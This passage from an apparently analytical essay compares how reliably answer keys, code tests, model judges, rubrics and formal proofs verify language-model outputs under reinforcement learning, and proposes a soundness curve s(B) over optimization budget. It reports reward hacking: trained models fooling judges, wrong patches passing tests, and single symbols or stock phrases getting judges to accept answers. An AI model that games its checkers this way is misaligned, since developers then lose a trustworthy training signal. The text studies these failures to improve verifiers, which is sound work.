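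| Mathematics with an answer key | 10% of correct answers rejected, no wrong ones accepted | No collapse in training against rules alone; one checker accepts some near misses | 0 for an exact match with a correct key | 3= → 3, measured |
| Code with tests | About 7% of accepted programs wrong | Wrong patches passed on 22% of tasks, or 58% for a stronger attacker that saw part of the fix | None for correctness on every input | 3= → 4, measured |
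| Informal proofs with model judges | Strictest panel accepted 1% of wrong proofs | Proofs overrated by a single judge rose from 3% to 8% in training | None | 5 → 5, inferred |
| Medicine and science with rubrics | 8–24% of verdicts disagreed with a panel | 65–75% of new credits wrong with a weak judge, 15–28% with a strong one | None | 6 → 6, measured |
| Open-ended writing | No agreed criterion to measure against | Outputs that fooled the training judge also fooled the reference judge | None | 7 → 7, inferred |

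The stricter standard changes the order of the rows less than one might expect. The top group changes most. The top four rows separate, although Wei and Karpathy treat mathematics and code as similarly verifiable. The clearest reversals are between different checkers for the same task.

### Answer keys and more accurate judges

On ordinary mathematics, rules that check answers against a key are more accurate on average than a typical model judge. With the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for one problem set, and assuming half of the answers are correct, the rules are right about 95% of the time and the judge about 75%.

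A judge can be more accurate than the key and still be worse to train against. When Huang and colleagues added their fine-tuned model to the rules, 73 of every 100 verdicts it changed corrected an error and the other 27 introduced one. The combination was therefore more accurate than the rules alone, but training collapsed only with the combination.

But adding the off-the-shelf model or xVerify also made the rules more accurate, and the trained models hacked neither. So under the stricter standard, answer keys move above some judges that are more accurate, but no one could have identified those judges from accuracy alone.

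Checking against answer keys probably has more room to improve in the sciences, where answers come in many forms. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions, so a fairly good judge would easily beat them on average accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that the more accurate fine-tuned checkers were easier to hack in science too.

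An answer key holds up because the only way to pass an exact comparison is to give the answer in the key. A judge model can be triggered to accept a response by features unrelated to the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which responses consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. Practical answer checkers lose some of the protection of exact comparison when they try to recognize equivalent answers. One checker in the survey accepts any answer that is off by one if the correct answer is at least 10,000.

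The guarantee also covers only the final answer, so a correct answer passes even if the reasoning behind it is worthless. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing if answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in one popular competition, and a 1 in 4 chance if there are four options. Beren (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design*, notes that an answer check can't distinguish honest work from an answer key stolen from another company. The key can also be wrong. In one sample of database questions that Gupta and Joshi cite, 62% had annotation errors.

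### Why code falls

On ordinary outputs, tests look about as accurate as answer keys. In the leaky-tests experiment, about 7% of accepted programs were wrong, after allowing for faults in the extra tests. If half of all programs are correct and the tests reject none of those, the tests are correct about 96% of the time, slightly better than the answer key's 95%.

The answer key's errors were all false negatives, which a producer can often avoid by changing its output format. But the tests' errors were false positives, and attacks like Rajan's can find more of them. Code therefore ranks below mathematics with an answer key under the stricter standard, even though the tests may be more accurate on average.

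Code probably doesn't fall below the tasks that rely on model judges, since AdvJudge-Zero found strings that fooled the judges in nearly every test. But no one has attacked a strict panel of proof graders in a comparable way, so the order of code and informal proofs is a guess. The comparison also depends on what the agent can change. If it can edit the tests, code belongs near the bottom of the table.

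### Why formal proof keeps its place only for the formal claim

Certificates and formal proofs rank equally on ordinary outputs, and a formal proof is itself a kind of certificate. Certificates rank higher when outputs are optimized against the checker, because their checkers can be simple enough that developers have proved them sound, while Lean's kernel has to handle a much richer language. The two might rank equally again if someone finished proving a Lean kernel correct.

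Both kinds of checking lose their lead if V* is the claim someone had in mind rather than the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements and tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with more than 99% for rule-based checking against an answer key. The figures come from different problems, and the system has the harder job because it works without a key. Still, its result shows that a process can be fairly unreliable even when its proof checker is nearly perfect.

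Formal proof therefore keeps second place for informal claims only if someone has carefully checked that the formal statement matches the claim. Similarly, a certificate may establish with certainty that a formula has no solution, but it shows that a protocol has no attack only if the protocol was translated correctly into that formula.

### The bottom of the table

The last three rows keep their order for different reasons. Developers can at least measure a judge's errors on informal proofs, whereas even a perfect rubric judge doesn't close the gap between the rubric and good advice. Rubric judges also vary a lot in accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria) ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%.

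Open-ended writing comes last mainly because people disagree about what is good. The model in the survey that learned to fool even the reference judge reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark. Ranking it last is an inference, because without an independent criterion it's hard to tell how much of a high score is error.

### Is a worst-case standard too strict?

One objection to the stricter standard is that it gives too much weight to the worst case, since real producers have limited time and skill, and training often works well with faulty checkers. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python tasks with three tests each. During training, they reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share p of the groups of programs.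 They then scored the trained model on 90 other tasks with the true tests.

The model trained on true results scored 0.890, averaged over two late evaluations. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score fell by less than one percentage point on average, and with 30% it fell by two. At 40% and above, it fell substantially. The samples are small, and the true drop at 20% could be as much as 2.9 points, so Plesner and colleagues don't claim a safe threshold.

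GRPO scores each program relative to its group, so reversing every result in a group turns each score into its negative. If this happens with probability p, the average training signal is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its usual strength. At p = 20%, the signal is 60% as strong but still points in the right direction, which is why training tolerates the errors. Rad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their J, which also equals 1 − 2p when both error rates are p.

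The effect of errors also depends on how they cluster. At an error rate of 10%, the final score was 0.883 when whole groups were reversed, 0.863 when individual programs were reversed, and 0.852 when single test results were reversed. True results gave 0.884 at the same point in training. Reversing individual programs or single test results can change which program in a group looks best, whereas reversing a whole group only flips the ranking. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting, so the differences are uncertain.

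These experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a task, so no trick worked reliably, and they note that these controlled errors don't represent a checker's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language model as judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs. Each judge was used in only one run, and it isn't clear how the trained model earned higher rewards from the smaller judge.

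Worst-case soundness already tolerates random errors, so the need to tolerate them is not an argument against the standard. If a checker has an independent 20% chance of accepting any wrong output each time it runs, its soundness error is only 0.2. The soundness error rises to 1 only when a producer can repeat an error at will.

The point about bounded producers is stronger. When soundness error is measured over all producers, it is 1 for the instructor's twenty tests, for a test suite that would take an expert a year to fool, and for a judge that accepts a single colon as an answer, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

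### Soundness as a function of optimization pressure

A graded standard keeps the worst case but limits the attacker's budget. For a given task, let

s(B) = the highest probability with which any producer with budget B gets a wrong output accepted.

The optimization budget B could be a number of tries, training steps or hours of computing. Since a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, s(B) never falls as B grows. When B is zero, s(B) describes ordinary producers, and when B is unlimited, it is the soundness error over all producers. Computational soundness in cryptography means that s(B) stays close to 0 for any feasible B.

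Two invented checkers show how an order can reverse. Checker R accepts each wrong output with a fresh 5% chance, whatever the output contains. Checker T accepts only 1% of ordinary wrong outputs, but certain rare phrases make it accept anything. An attacker with its own copy of each checker tries B random phrases, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, and then submits one wrong output. Practice doesn't help against R, so its curve is flat at 5%. Against T, the attacker fails only if none of its phrases worked and the output isn't in the ordinary 1%, so

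s(B) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999^B.

| Phrases tried (B) | Checker R | Checker T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10.4% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 5% | over 99.9% |

On ordinary outputs, T makes a fifth as many false positives as R, but R becomes safer beyond about 410 phrases. T is therefore the better choice for picking the best of ten answers, but probably not for training against a checker, since even the small arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues each involved scoring 128,000 outputs.

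Researchers have measured parts of such curves. *Goodhart's Law Example* quotes an early experiment on school mathematics in which a learned checker picked the best of many solutions. Results improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, apparently because the search began to find solutions that fooled the checker. For code, Rajan's success rate rose with a newer attacker and again when that attacker could see part of the fix. Kirchner and colleagues counted how many training steps a sneaky prover needed to find an exploit, which also locates the point where a curve turns upwards.

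The curve also makes it easier to compare remedies. *We need to RL less* attributes reward hacking to too much optimization pressure, and training less means stopping further to the left on the same curve. Hardening a judge moves the steep part to the right. Adding a second monitor creates a new checker with its own curve because training then optimizes against the combination, as Beren points out. Of these remedies, only a proof of soundness caps the curve at every budget in the class the proof covers.

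Measured curves give only lower bounds on s(B), and budgets don't translate well between attackers. A model in training doesn't try phrases at random, so it may never write the phrase that works, or it may happen to write it once and then repeat it thousands of times because training rewarded it.
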